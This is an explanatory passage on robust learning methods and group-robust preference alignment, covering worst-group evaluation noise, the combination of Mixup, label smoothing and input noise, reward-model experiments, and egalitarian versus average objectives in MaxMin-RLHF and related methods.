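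Worst-group scores generally need careful interpretation because sampling noise pulls the lowest score down. If five groups all have a true accuracy of 70% and each is tested on 100 answers, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 65%. With 20 groups, it will average about 61%. For this reason, *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026), which studies prompts tuned for the worst group, measures how reported gains depend on which group scores lowest and how many groups the researchers define.

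### Three choices behind robust methods

A developer may face mistaken labels, shifted prompts and too little data at once. Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, describe many robust methods by three choices. The first is a reference distribution P, which may be the training data or an altered version of them. The second is a set U(P) of distributions around it, and the third is a rule Φ, which takes either the best or the worst member of the set:

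$$\min_\theta\ \Phi_{Q\in U(P)}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[L(\theta)]$$

Under this description, KLDPO and Dr. DPO use the same reference distribution and the same kind of set, and differ only in the rule. Other methods change the reference distribution and need no set around it. Mixup, for example, trains on blends of two examples and their labels, and label smoothing moves some probability from the recorded label to the alternatives.

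Hanselle and colleagues call a combination redundant if retuning one of its parts would give the same model. In linear regression with squared error and an intercept, Mixup alone returns the ordinary least-squares solution, and adding Gaussian noise to the inputs is equivalent to a ridge penalty. Applying Mixup before the noise has the same effect as using more noise alone. If the blending proportions are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the penalty is 1.5 times as strong as with the noise alone.

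Label smoothing and input noise together can shrink coefficients in a way that neither can alone. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 1 and 4 and ordinary coefficients of 1 each. Input noise, acting as a ridge penalty of strength 1, shrinks the coefficients to 0.5 and 0.8, and smoothing that scales the labels by 0.9 reduces them further to 0.45 and 0.72. A stronger ridge penalty that brought the first coefficient to 0.45 would leave the second at 0.77, while smoothing alone would keep the two equal.

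Mixup is not redundant for a model that is nonlinear in its input. For example, the curve y = x² exactly fits three points with inputs −1, 0 and 1 and targets 1, 0 and 1. An equal blend of the outer two points has input 0 and target 1, but the curve gives 0 at that input, so Mixup pulls the model away from a perfect fit. Hanselle and colleagues give a similar counterexample for logistic regression. A developer using neural networks therefore has to test which combinations help.

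They ran such experiments on CIFAR-10 photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur and fog, and on Anthropic's preference data. For the preference data, they trained the reward model on comparisons about helpfulness and tested it on comparisons about harmlessness. The table shows the error rates of the best single method and the best combination for each kind of data used to choose them. Ordinary training gave error rates of 25.1% on CIFAR-10 and 49.0% on the preference data.

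| Data used to choose the method | Images: single / combined | Preferences: single / combined |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as the training data | 24.4% / 24.0% | 48.0% / 47.4% |
| Other kinds of corruption | 16.7% / 14.8% | not tested |
| Same shift as the test | 14.0% / 12.2% | 38.6% / 32.1% |

Combinations helped much more when the developer could choose them using data from a shifted setting. On the preference task, input noise alone would have given an error of 38.8%, but choosing with the helpfulness data led to a method with an error of 48.0%. For images, combining three methods gave the lowest error, and adding a fourth or fifth did not reduce it further.

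Exponential reweighting alone had almost no effect on the reward model's error, which was 49.2%. Hanselle and colleagues let the search choose between optimistic and pessimistic weights, since an example with a high loss may be either mislabelled or rare. The search mostly chose pessimistic weights for images and chose optimistic ones slightly more often for preferences, but there were only a handful of selections. The reward model was a small network on top of a frozen language model that had already seen this preference data, so a full-sized reward model might behave differently.

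### Whether to serve the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues base their objective on the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, under which society should maximise the welfare of its worst-off members. The rule is attractive in preference learning because each group's share of the data often depends on whom the developer happened to hire, and a group isn't entitled to decide what everyone else receives just because it supplied ten times as many annotators.

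The main alternative is to maximise average satisfaction among users. Suppose 90% of users rate answer A at 8 and the other 10% rate it at 3, while everyone rates answer B at 4. The egalitarian rule chooses B, which raises the minority's rating by one point and lowers the average from 7.5 to 4. A defender of the average can reasonably call this a poor trade, but an egalitarian can reply that averaging would allow almost any harm to a small enough minority. Ramesh and colleagues concede that the worst-group aim may be too conservative and offer a parameter for moving between the two aims, but setting it requires the same ethical judgement.

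Both positions assume that a developer can compare satisfaction across groups, but preference data are a poor basis for such comparisons. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score in one group's reward model leaves its predictions unchanged but can change which group MaxMin-RLHF treats as worst off. Comparing losses avoids this problem, but a group whose members choose at random can never have an average loss below 0.69, so it may remain the worst group whatever the model does. A better method would be to compare each group's result with the best that group could achieve, as minimax regret does in reinforcement learning.

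The worst-group aim is easiest to defend when the groups' wishes are compatible. In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones. Training with a single reward model produced long positive reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short positive ones. When groups want opposite things, the same aim can give a small group something close to a veto. That may be right if the group asks not to be insulted, but it is hard to justify if the group wants the model to insult others. Majority rule has no built-in protection against such demands either, so developers need some limits that do not depend on counting preferences.

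Such disagreements may be common. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) examined votes from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. For the five most disputed pairs of models, groups differed on which model they preferred 42–47% of the time, mostly between English and other languages. The paper proposes choosing among several models at random, with probabilities that protect the worst-off group. This raised that group's win rate and left the best-served groups only slightly worse off.

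Developers can also train models to give different groups different answers. *PAFO* (2026) trains a reward model on all the data and then fine-tunes a copy on the minority's comparisons. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) compares each answer with others scored by the same group's standards. Tailoring answers works well for matters of taste, such as length or tone, but badly for questions of fact, where it could mean telling each group what it already believes. It also cannot help when a model moderates a shared forum, because the same rules have to apply to everyone there.
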